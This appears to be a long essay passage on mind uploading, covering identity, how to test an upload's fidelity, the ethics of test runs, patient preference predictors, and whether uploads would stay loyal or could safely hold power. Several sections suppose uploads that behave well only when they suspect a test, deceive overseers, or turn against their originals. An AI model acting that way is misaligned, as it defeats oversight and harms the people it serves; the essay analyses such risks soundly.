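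Memory mattered more in earlier experiments. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes a story in which surgeons transplant Jim's brain into another body. Participants tended to agree that the patient was "still Jim" if his memories survived, and to disagree if they did not. Both sets of results can be right, because someone who loses all his memories has changed far more than someone who loses 5%.

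Critics suspect that participants who call someone a different person may only mean that she is very unlike her old self. If so, the findings are evidence about similarity rather than survival. Strohminger and Nichols note that people do think a partly changed self can partly survive, which is closer to Parfit's view than to an all-or-nothing one.

*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that changes for the better disrupt identity too. It also reports that judgments of identity depend on who makes them, since people who score higher for psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none. An upload that had become a psychopath might therefore be unusually ready to insist it was still the same person.

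### What neuroscientists and biostasis practitioners expect

We don't know whether a scan could preserve 95% of anyone's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists to imagine an animal's brain preserved with chemicals and extreme cold under ideal conditions. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median.

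Respondents also estimated the chance that an emulation could accurately reproduce the original animal's memory-related behaviour. The median was 40% if researchers had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had recorded from that animal before preserving it. Respondents' median dates for a 50% chance of a first emulation were 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Only 33 of the 312 respondents specialised in how the brain stores memories. The questions were about behaviour, so a respondent could answer 100% without believing that the emulation would be conscious.

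In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. The researchers asked whether emulation "done optimally", on brain-like hardware if necessary, would revive the respondents themselves, or someone they knew who had signed up for preservation.

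| Would emulation be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no. The sample is tiny, and people who work on preserving brains have reasons to hope that their work succeeds. The question asked only about the best possible emulation, so the 16 who leaned towards yes did not say how many errors they would accept, and greater fidelity would presumably not change the minds of the five who leaned towards no.

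One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody who looked forward to emulation would by definition be enthusiastic about it, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to be in a computer. An upload's opinion about whether it has survived is therefore mainly evidence of what the original believed. Chalmers expects that most people will accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it and say that everything seems the same. Courts and families may well treat such uploads as the original people. But a perfect copy would say that everything seems the same even if the biological theory were true and the friend were dead.

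## Which tests could show that a simulation is good enough, and may they be run?

An upload's own word is poor evidence that it is a good copy, because an upload that had become a psychopath might sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Its users would need tests, and three proposals are detailed enough to examine, although nobody can try them on a human upload yet.

### Judges who know the person

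In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a personalised version as the limit of their "social role-fit" level. In this version, the judges know the original person, and the upload passes if they can't tell which of the two is answering.

Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain how to run this test. In a fair version, the woman's sister, her oldest friend and a colleague might each prepare questions. Before every conversation, a computer randomly picks either the woman or her upload to answer, and afterwards the judge guesses which it was. The computer delays quick replies so that speed doesn't give the upload away, which means someone has already decided that speed doesn't matter.

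If a judge guesses right in 50 of 100 conversations, which is chance level, the testers can be 95% confident only that her long-run success rate is between about 40% and 60%. An upload that gave itself away completely in one conversation out of five would raise that rate only to 60%, so the result barely rules out such an upload. Judges would need about 96 million conversations to show that the distance *d* was no more than the 0.0002 required of the government adviser. The testers would learn more by asking what gave the upload away, because one cruel remark could matter more than the overall score.

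If the scan destroys the brain, the original can't take part. The testers could record her answers beforehand and ask the upload the same questions, but it might just remember what she said. Friends know her only from the situations they have shared with her, and a grieving friend may want the upload to pass. This test would suit an upload meant to keep the family company much better than one meant to advise a government.

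### A modeller against an equally able judge

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed a judge that could improve with practice. One AI, the modeller, builds the simulation. Another, the distinguisher, tries to tell the simulation's behaviour from the real system's. Ideally the two are equally competent. Engineers have trained image generators in a similar way, with one neural network producing pictures and another trying to spot the fakes.

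In each round, the distinguisher receives a record of behaviour and estimates the probability that it came from the original. It then learns the answer and adjusts its method, while the modeller changes the simulation to remove whatever gave it away. They continue until the distinguisher does no better than chance. If the original would produce a record *y* with probability *P*(*y*) and the simulation would produce it with probability *Q*(*y*), and both sources are equally likely, the best possible estimate is

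*P*(*y*) / (*P*(*y*) + *Q*(*y*))

Suppose the original lies in one conversation out of 1,000 and the upload in two. If the distinguisher sees a lie, it should assign a probability of one third to the speaker being the original. Because lies are so rare, a distinguisher that saw one conversation at a time would be right only 50.05% of the time. If it saw 10,000 conversations from the same source, they would contain about 10 lies if the source was the original and 20 if it was the upload, and it could guess correctly about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the distinguisher can recognise a lie.

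Christiano thought that learning to detect relevant differences was "probably easy if the agent is powerful and the difference is really important". He expected Yudkowsky to consider it "way too hard to count on". Each view is plausible for some faults. If a skew in serotonin made an upload callous, it would probably affect thousands of everyday choices, and a powerful agent could find the pattern. But a treasurer who is honest only because she fears exposure leaves the same records as a sincerely honest one until she can lie safely. An important difference is worth looking for, but the records may contain no sign of it.

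Christiano suggested that the modeller could also provide intermediate results or simulated measurements of the brain, though he doubted that this would help. Two AIs built in the same way might also miss the same faults. A very capable distinguisher would also detect harmless differences, such as a reply that came a millisecond late, so the modeller might spend most of its effort correcting those.

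### A battery of standard tests

Linssen and Koene propose giving the original and the upload a large set of tests and comparing the two profiles. Some of the tests would measure how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how correlated and synchronised their activity is, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These measures could reveal the false synchrony caused by long time steps. It would be harder to say what a difference meant for the person, because scientists can't yet interpret spikes in general.

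Other tests come from clinics and psychology laboratories. In the N-back test, people watch a sequence of letters and respond when a letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Linssen and Koene also mention mazes, planning puzzles, manual dexterity, storytelling, tests of professional skill, and questions about specific personal memories. Most of their examples measure skills. They mention tests of social understanding and prosocial behaviour but don't describe any. The testers could add an experiment with money and electric shocks, like the one that showed that citalopram affects people's aversion to causing harm.

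The upload's score should match the original's, even if that score is low. If the original had dyslexia, Linssen and Koene expect her upload to have it too. Testers could measure the match by dividing each difference between their scores by the amount the original's own score usually varies between two sittings, much as normalised accuracy allows for people's inconsistent survey answers.

| Test | Original | Her usual variation | Upload A | Upload B |
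|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters remembered, out of 20 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| Reading errors per page | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Personal memories, out of 50 | 46 | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Average difference, in units of her usual variation | | | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Upload B does at least as well as upload A on every test but is a much worse copy. An average can also be misleading, because an upload that matched the original exactly on 99 tests but differed by 20 units on a test of concern for others would have an average difference of only 0.2. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that an overall measure of fidelity is hard to define, that no standard battery of tests exists, and that it isn't clear which scores would be good enough.

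The testers can't require every score to match. If each of 100 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect copy will fail about five, and its chance of passing them all is 0.6%. So somebody has to set pass marks that allow some failures.

Linssen and Koene suggest checking each test's reliability, for example by splitting it in half and comparing the scores on the two halves. They would also run versions of the emulation with different time steps or numerical precision. If the scores changed, the original settings were probably too coarse. Comparing versions could expose errors in the computation but not errors in the scan, which every version would inherit.

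They write that even a comprehensive battery is a "necessary, but not sufficient" test of fidelity. Someone who left a biological body behind could reasonably develop different needs, desires and goals, so a personality test might show a difference even in a faultless copy. They therefore suggest testing soon after the upload starts. But some copying faults, such as an error in how synapses strengthen with use, would take time to appear. The testers would need to repeat the battery months or years later, when they could no longer easily tell a fault from an ordinary reaction to life as an upload.

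### Rare faults and unfamiliar situations

All three tests can miss a fault that seldom shows. If an upload fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one hour per trial, without breaks |
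|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 29 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 342 years |

These counts are valid only if the trials are independent and match the conditions of actual use. Tests of an upload could easily fail both requirements.

If the testers reset an upload to the same state and asked it the same question 30,000 times, they would learn little more than from asking a few times. Varied questions would help, but the conversations would still not be independent tests, because a person's values carry over from one to the next. Thirty thousand conversations with one upload may show that it rarely lies to testers, but they amount to a single trial of the uploading method, so they provide almost no evidence of how often the method corrupts people.

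Drug researchers use the same rule and know its limits. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that a study found none. If testers recognise only one failure in ten, 30,000 conversations with no recorded failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 conversations gave the upload a chance to do serious harm undetected, the upper limit on the failure rate in those situations is 1 in 100.

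No number of trials can limit how often a simulation might fail in a situation that the tests never include. The testers could try to stage such a situation, for example by convincing an upload that nobody would ever check its accounts. If it suspected a test and behaved well, they could restore it from a backup, so that it forgot the attempt, and try a better deception. They could also leave a copy alone for a simulated century to see how solitude affects its judgement. These experiments would be more informative than a memory quiz, but few people would allow them on a human being.

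### When a test run might be a person

If the simulated brains were conscious, Yudkowsky's millions of ten-second test runs would be mindcrime. Arbital's article on mindcrime credits the term to Bostrom and explains that the danger also exists outside uploading. The best way to predict a person may be to run a model so detailed that it is itself a person, and an AI could run many such models of each human being. The resulting harm might far exceed that of any atrocity in history.

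How bad the ten-second runs would be depends on why ending a life is wrong. A million of them would contain about 116 days of experience in total. Someone who cares only about the amount and pleasantness of experience might consider a million calm runs a minor matter, while someone who thinks killing a person is wrong in itself would count each run as a death.

The harm done by testing may also depend on how much the runs differ. Kent asks how much moral weight many emulations of one brain should get if all of them are conscious. If identical copies counted as one, repeating a test exactly would add little harm. But an AI comparing uploading methods would deliberately make its candidates different, and even those that started almost alike would soon diverge because of chaos.

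Some writers deny that deleting an emulation is like killing a human being. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that the moral difference may be that anyone with access to an emulation's code can read it, trace it and back it up, which he conjectures nobody can do to a biological brain. *Law without law* (2017) develops a theory of physics that starts from what observers experience. It concludes that starting a simulation doesn't create an observer and that stopping it doesn't kill one, but leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer would make someone more likely to suffer. Neither argument would therefore excuse a painful test.

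Ordinary researchers could cause similar harm without a superintelligent AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is barely coherent. The company often rolls her back to earlier, more productive states, and tests which states suit which tasks. Each step is a normal way to improve software, and no one has to decide to mistreat a person.

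### Checking only small circuits

Yudkowsky's remedy is a local standard of faithfulness. Under it, the AI would never run more than about two cortical columns, so its tests would presumably never create a person.

It also couldn't use any of the three tests above until the upload was finished, because two columns of cortex can't talk to a friend or recall a childhood. The AI would have no direct check on memory or character, on chemicals that arrive from distant parts of the brain, or on systematic errors too small to see in any one circuit. The first test of the whole brain would be running the upload, which would already be somebody by then.

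Sandberg and Bostrom describe other checks that don't need a whole mind. Researchers can grow an artificial network of neurons in software, cut it into virtual slices, and see how well their reconstruction software recovers wiring they already know. This could reveal that the software misses small synapses more often than large ones. Researchers can also simulate the same system at several levels of detail. Ideally, they would compare the simpler versions with a "gold standard" model at the finest possible level, to see how far they can simplify before anything noticeable changes. This would be fairly safe if they kept to small circuits, but they would learn only about changes that are noticeable at that scale.

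The limit of two columns also relies on the assumption that a simulation of that size is too small to be a person. Yudkowsky had earlier called for a "nonperson predicate", a test that may wrongly flag harmless programs but never clears a program that is a person. A size limit is a crude version of such a test. Two columns like those in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* would have about 154,000 neurons, slightly more than a fly's brain. Hardly anyone thinks a fly is a person, but some people think flies can suffer. One commenter on Arbital's article objected that it switches between "sapient" and "sentient" without saying which matters. A limit that prevents an AI from creating people might still allow it to create many creatures that feel pain.

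A more general nonperson predicate would be hard to build. Another commenter pointed out that if a test involves running a program and asking whether it feels conscious, the harm has already been done by the time the program answers. People also couldn't safely ask an AI to predict what they would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, because the AI's models of them might be detailed enough to be conscious.

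### Sandberg's rules for emulation research

Sandberg proposed a "principle of analogy" for the treatment of emulations in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Under this principle, as BioEdge quotes it, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, they shouldn't pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy, because he expected no agreement or easy proof about whether software can suffer.

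He suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he also wanted researchers to give their subjects a good quality of life, which might mean improving virtual surroundings that turned out to be too boring.

Measures such as painkillers are cheap compared with building an emulation, but they can spoil a test of fidelity. A painkiller changes the signals at many synapses in the same direction, which is the kind of shift the testers are trying to detect. If an upload passed while it was unable to feel pain, the testers still wouldn't know how it behaves when it can feel pain. They could still use painkillers when checking its memory or arithmetic.

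Under Sandberg's principle, researchers could not treat failed human emulations as waste. He told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after. He said researchers might not be allowed to switch these emulations off, and it was uncertain whether they could store them while trying to make better ones. MercatorNet quotes his warning that there could be a large number of emulation "patients". A project that expected a hundred failures before its first success would therefore need to plan care for a hundred people.

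Backups complicate the ethics of ending a run. Death is normally bad partly because it permanently ends a person's experience. An emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup would lose only the memories formed since that backup, and Sandberg thought this "partial death" seemed less bad. He left open whether an emulation could volunteer for a painful or even lethal experiment if it would be restored afterward. This would violate current research ethics, but he noted that views on acceptable suffering and risk have changed before.

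Sandberg also thought that to find out whether software can suffer, people would have to build a human emulation and ask it, because argument alone could not settle the question. His position is uncomfortable because, under his own principle, researchers should treat that emulation as a person from the start. Its answer would also be weaker evidence than he implies, since an upload that copied the original's behaviour perfectly would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

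### Safety against restraint

The case for testing is that an untested upload could harm far more people than the tests would. One extreme response listed in Arbital's article is to ignore mindcrime until humanity spreads beyond its own star, because the harm is small compared with everything the future might contain. But the article warns against tolerating mindcrime "temporarily", since a fast AI could do enormous harm in that time. The extreme response also assumes that the tests would greatly improve safety. If the dangerous faults appear only in untested situations, people could accept millions of deaths and still release a dangerous upload.

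Much of the useful evidence doesn't require millions of people. One upload could have 30,000 hour-long conversations, with rest between them, over roughly ten years and take the battery of tests every few months, while leading a tolerable life with friends and work. Nobody would have to delete it. Its copies would start with the same character, so they would not need to repeat the tests it had passed. This would be slow, because an upload that can think a hundred times faster than a human gains little from its speed while human judges are questioning it.

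This approach can't measure how often an uploading method fails, because that takes thousands of uploads, so safety and restraint really do conflict here. The least harmful option is probably to do without a failure rate and rely only on particular uploads that have passed their own tests, never on the method's reputation. An AI searching through whole brains by trial and error would be much harder to justify, because it would create the most people and treat every failure as disposable.

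Even tests on a single upload need someone's consent. The person being scanned can consent beforehand, but *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation is bound by a contract it did not sign, and whether researchers may terminate it if it stops cooperating. An emulation that runs for ten seconds has no time to consent, while one that runs for years might refuse to continue. The testers would then not know whether the refusal came from a fault in the emulation or matched what the original person would have done.

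## When could a simulation be trusted to act for the person?

Before a simulation signs contracts or refuses surgery in somebody's name, its users need reason to believe that it knows what the person would choose and that it will choose for the person's sake. A swindler who has studied a widow for years may know exactly what she wants and use that knowledge to rob her, and her devoted son may guess her wishes wrong.

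### How well families predict a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, someone else must decide about her treatment. If she left no advance directive (written instructions for this situation), or one that doesn't cover what has happened, the decision usually falls to a surrogate, such as her husband or daughter. In many countries the surrogate should use "substituted judgement", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what she would have decided if she could, and a moral claim, that the right choice is the one she would have made.

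Because an unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate chose correctly, researchers test surrogates of people who can still decide. They describe imaginary illnesses, ask these people which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

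Later reviews found similar results with more variation. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. They also cite a study of 300 pairs in which surrogates did better if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail, so conversation may help after all. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End-of-Life Medical Decision-Making*, reviewed 25 studies and found that most reported poor agreement, though their methods were uneven.

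Surrogates also tend to overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people over 50 about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. A family could be similarly overconfident that an upload is choosing as the original person would have.

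A surrogate may guess a patient's wishes well without using any special knowledge of the patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule based on opinion surveys. It predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that nobody wants it otherwise. In the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The rule uses no information about the individual patient except her medical prospects, so a simulation could match a surrogate's accuracy without knowing anything about her values.

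### A predictor trained on the patient's own records

An upload made by a destructive scan couldn't help a living patient, but a model built from records might. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training a language model on material from or about one patient, such as her emails, health records, answers to questionnaires, and choices between hypothetical treatments. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she would be.

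In one example, a 26-year-old woman, S, has been in a vegetative state for six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. An earlier, survey-based type of predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse it. The personalised version might find evidence in her own writing that she would accept it.

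*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to published criticisms, including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox's argument that respect for a patient requires understanding her reasons, which a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather wanted treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a predictor could point to an email in which the patient had discussed a similar case, for people to judge its relevance. This is a good reply when the email exists and people can read it, but a language model can also produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

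Other critics object that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this in conversations about their future care, and that the predictor could use other records. They respond to the demand that predictions be certain by arguing that no surrogate can offer certainty either.

A harder question is whether the predictor should follow what a patient would choose or what she values. Suppose a patient badly wants to live but has always refused injections because she is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that the predictor should recommend what fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused. A faithful upload would keep the fear and refuse the injection. To overrule it, somebody would have to decide that the fear was an obstacle to her values rather than one of them, and her behaviour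 alone can't settle that.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can use it directly, and if they don't, the model has too little information to predict what she would want. This objection is weaker when the evidence consists of hundreds of small hints, since no relative could read and weigh twenty years of emails in an afternoon. But a program that found the most relevant passages and showed them to the family might provide much of the benefit, and the family could check its work.

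### What the first tests found

The first working predictor came from a team that included Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The team built one model from demographic facts, another from information likely to be in health records, and a third that added more about the person's preferences. All three models, with accuracy of up to 70.6%, predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did.

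That isn't much better than a guess. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right that often. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's information about individuals added only about seven percentage points to its accuracy.

Language models have had mixed results at predicting patients' choices. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a similar test on 50 synthetic patients generated from real people's choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in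 *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier successes involved data in which everyone wanted much the same things, so it was still unclear whether a model could predict individuals whose preferences differed. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's moral choices after seeing 20 of that person's earlier ones. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. But they did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right up to 82% of the time. This is evidence against simply showing a language model some examples, but weaker evidence against the personalised predictor, which would be trained further on the patient's records.

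Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. They take that figure from Park and colleagues' simulations of survey participants, but it is a normalised score that allows for people's inconsistency in their own answers. Nobody has adjusted the surrogates' 68% accuracy in the same way. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the adjustment would raise the surrogates' score to 85% too.

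### How likely it must be to choose correctly

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that it makes the right choice, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. If waiting neither gains nor loses anything, acting is better when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a wrong choice would lose four times as much as a right one would gain, the simulation must be more than 80% likely to be right. If it would lose 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. Waiting can also do harm, because a patient may get worse while her family thinks. If *G* is the gain from a right choice, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *W* the loss from waiting, the threshold falls to (*L* − *W*)/(*G* + *L*).

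| Loss from a wrong choice | Threshold if waiting costs nothing | Threshold if waiting loses as much as a right choice would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 0.50 | 0 (always act) |
| 4 times the gain | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 9 times the gain | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 99 times the gain | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If a mistake would do four times as much harm as a correct choice would do good, a prediction should be at least 80% likely to be right before anyone acts on it. Human surrogates, at 68%, and the Swiss predictor, at about 70%, both fall short, so neither should settle such a decision when doctors can keep the patient stable while they look for more evidence. In an emergency, where the threshold might be 60%, following either would be better than doing nothing.

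When a decision has to be made, the simulation should be compared with whoever would otherwise make it. Suppose a right choice gains 1 and a wrong choice loses 4. A surrogate who is right 68% of the time averages 0.68 − 0.32 × 4 = −0.60, and a simulation that is right 75% of the time averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Both are worse than waiting, if waiting does no harm, but when nobody can wait, the simulation does less harm than the surrogate. A patient with no family has even more to gain from an imperfect predictor, because the alternative may be a doctor who has never met her.

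This comparison counts all mistakes as equally serious. A simulation could be right more often than a patient's husband and still do more harm, if its mistakes were about whether to keep her alive and his were about minor treatments.

A surrogate and a predictor may be more useful together. Suppose the surrogate is right 68% of the time and the predictor 70%, on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 57% of questions, and those shared answers will be right about 83% of the time, above the 80% threshold. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 52% of the time, so the family should look for more evidence if it can. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, since both answers may be based on what most people want, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence of what the patient wants.

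The threshold also applies to each decision separately. A predictor that is right 70% of the time overall might be 95% likely to be right about one patient and only 50% likely to be right about another, and its users need to know which. In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues warn that language models can word their answers just as confidently when the evidence is poor, so people might give a prediction too much weight. They suggest that the predictor calculate and report its own uncertainty. Testers could then check whether predictions with a stated probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

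### Whether a copy would be loyal to its original

A surrogate who knows a person's wishes may still not follow them. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some apparent mistakes may occur because the partners would accept different levels of risk, not because the surrogate misread the other's wishes. A predictor that only gives advice and has no wishes avoids part of this problem, but an upload does not, because it would have interests of its own.

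Some people who hope to make AI safe through uploading think that an upload's loyalty has a natural source, since it begins with its original's values. They distinguish two claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical upload cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: it is possible to make an upload whose aims almost perfectly match its original's. It could even act purely as the original's agent, pursuing the desires she had before the upload and giving no special weight to its own welfare.

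Supporters are confident of the weak claim. They expect that such an upload would protect its original and try to improve her life if it became the most powerful being in the world. They think the strong claim is roughly true of some people but not everyone.

The weak claim may be enough to keep the original alive, but it doesn't justify trusting an upload with her money. Suppose the upload gives her interests one-tenth of the weight it gives its own. It cares about her, but it would still accept any deal that cost her £1,000 and earned the upload more than £100.

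A more accurate copy is not necessarily more loyal, because many human wishes refer to the person who has them. If a mathematician wants a theorem to be proved, no matter by whom, her upload can share that wish without conflict. But if she wants to prove it herself, her upload will want to be the one who proves it, and the two become rivals. Similarly, a perfect copy of a selfish woman would put its own interests ahead of hers. Engineers could try to change the upload so that its selfish wishes were about the original instead, but that would make it less faithful, and they would have to know how her brain represents herself.

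Mistreatment could turn even a generous upload against its original. If its original made it work constantly for no reward, the upload might try to escape and take over the life it remembers as its own. Torture could probably make almost any upload betray its original. Supporters regard these as avoidable mistakes, along with running an upload so fast that it goes insane. At 10,000 times normal speed, the upload would live through about nine years while its original slept for eight hours, and everyone it knew would seem almost motionless.

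Slower changes are harder to avoid. From the moment of copying, the upload and the original have different experiences, so their values may diverge. If both are alive, the upload would have to keep studying the original to know what she now wants. Even supporters suspect that strong loyalty would usually decay into the weak kind, or worse. If the scan killed the original, the upload can't consult her. It could stay loyal to the wishes she had when she died, but its memory and interpretation of those wishes would change as it did.

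### Whether an accurate copy is wise enough to hold power

An accurate, loyal upload could still choose badly because it would inherit its original's failings. Critics of the plan point out that people's feelings about what matters are vague and often conflict. If there are facts about the right way to turn these feelings into definite goals, an upload might lack the philosophical skill to discover them or never be interested enough to try. If there are no such facts, a person's values may be whatever she would settle on after long thought, and running her mind may be the only way to find out.

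Supporters lean towards the second view but deny that their plan depends on it. Their main aim is to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Once uploads had done that, there would be plenty of time for philosophy, and only some of the uploads would need to succeed. Critics doubt that a safety plan should rely on either view, since philosophers are unlikely to agree soon.

The critics also fear that power may corrupt uploads who control the resources of whole stars or galaxies, since even a person who has been kind all her life has never faced that much temptation. Supporters propose choosing the first uploads carefully for their philosophical ability and then regulating the society of uploads that follows, though they admit this would be hard. Uploads might be easier to monitor than people, but any cruelty could be on a much larger scale.

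Carefully selecting the first people to upload creates a political problem. Philosophical ability tends to go with atheism, for example, so religious people might object that the chosen uploads didn't represent them. The first uploads would also have to share their power by uploading others, and nobody could guarantee that they would. A supporter's promise that he would do so himself reassures only people who already trust him.

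Supporters would accept losing perhaps 10 to 20% of what the future could be worth if this saved humanity from extinction. That is a reason to prefer uploads to a more dangerous AI, just as a mediocre surrogate may be better than none, but it doesn't show that uploads would be safe rulers. The critics would rather pause AI development for several decades and use the time to improve human intelligence and understand philosophical reasoning. Supporters like the idea, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a pause is possible. They doubt that governments could maintain one, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and the rules would have to become stricter every year.

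### Limits on what a simulation may decide

People can give a simulation partial authority. Earp and colleagues recommend that the personalised predictor advise the family and medical team, who remain responsible for the decision. Surrogates seem to want this too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Some participants also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

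Advice influences decisions even when it isn't binding. A grieving family may struggle to reject a precise answer from a machine, and relatives who disagree with it may feel they have to prove it wrong. Limiting a simulation to an advisory role is a safeguard only if people sometimes overrule its advice.

A simulation with authority of its own could be limited to certain tasks. It makes sense to let it renew a magazine subscription at 70% accuracy, since a wrong choice does about as much harm as a right one does good, but not to let it sell the person's house. The person could set these limits herself while she was still able to, much as Earp and colleagues would let patients choose which records a predictor uses and how much weight it gets. The limits would need to cover the combined effect of its decisions as well as each single decision, because a thousand small purchases can cost as much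 as one large one.

A time limit would reduce the danger from drift. The upload's authority might end after a year unless it passed new tests. That year should be measured in the upload's own time, since an upload running at 100 times normal speed would live through a century in one calendar year. Its users could instead restart it from the original scan every year. That would undo the drift, but also erase a year of the upload's life each time and leave it with an increasingly outdated picture of the world.

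Reversible decisions require less accuracy. Suppose that a wrong choice would lose 99 times what a right choice would gain, but other people would notice and completely undo 95% of such mistakes. The expected loss from a mistake falls to 4.95 times the gain, and the accuracy threshold drops from 99% to about 83%. Human reviewers would need time to check, so an upload's decisions might have to wait several days before taking effect, which would remove much of the benefit of its speed. The calculation also applies only to honest mistakes, because a disloyal upload would look for the 5% of harmful choices that nobody notices.

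### Whether a conscious copy may be made to serve

Continuous work probably does not harm a language model that predicts a patient's wishes, but it might seriously harm a conscious upload. The upload could reasonably ask why it should spend its life managing someone else's affairs.

Even if the original agreed to the arrangement before the scan, and the upload remembers agreeing, her consent doesn't justify service without end. If the upload is a new person, the original promised somebody else's labour. If it is a continuation of her, it may be bound by her promises, but people who promise to do a job can normally resign from it.

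Someone considering making a copy of herself could ask which terms she would accept if she didn't know whether she would wake up as the original or the upload. She would probably insist on rest, pleasant surroundings, some reward and the right to leave. These terms would make the upload less convenient to use, since somebody else would have to be ready to take over, but they would also remove some of its reasons to turn against her.

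Some uploads might be so attached to their originals that they would gladly serve them. Choosing only such volunteers seems less troubling than altering a reluctant upload until it enjoys serving. The alteration would change the values the upload was supposed to represent, so its users would have less reason to believe it chose as the original would have. If the upload had no right to resign, its users could also miss a warning, because a wish to leave might be the first sign that it no longer shared its original's aims.

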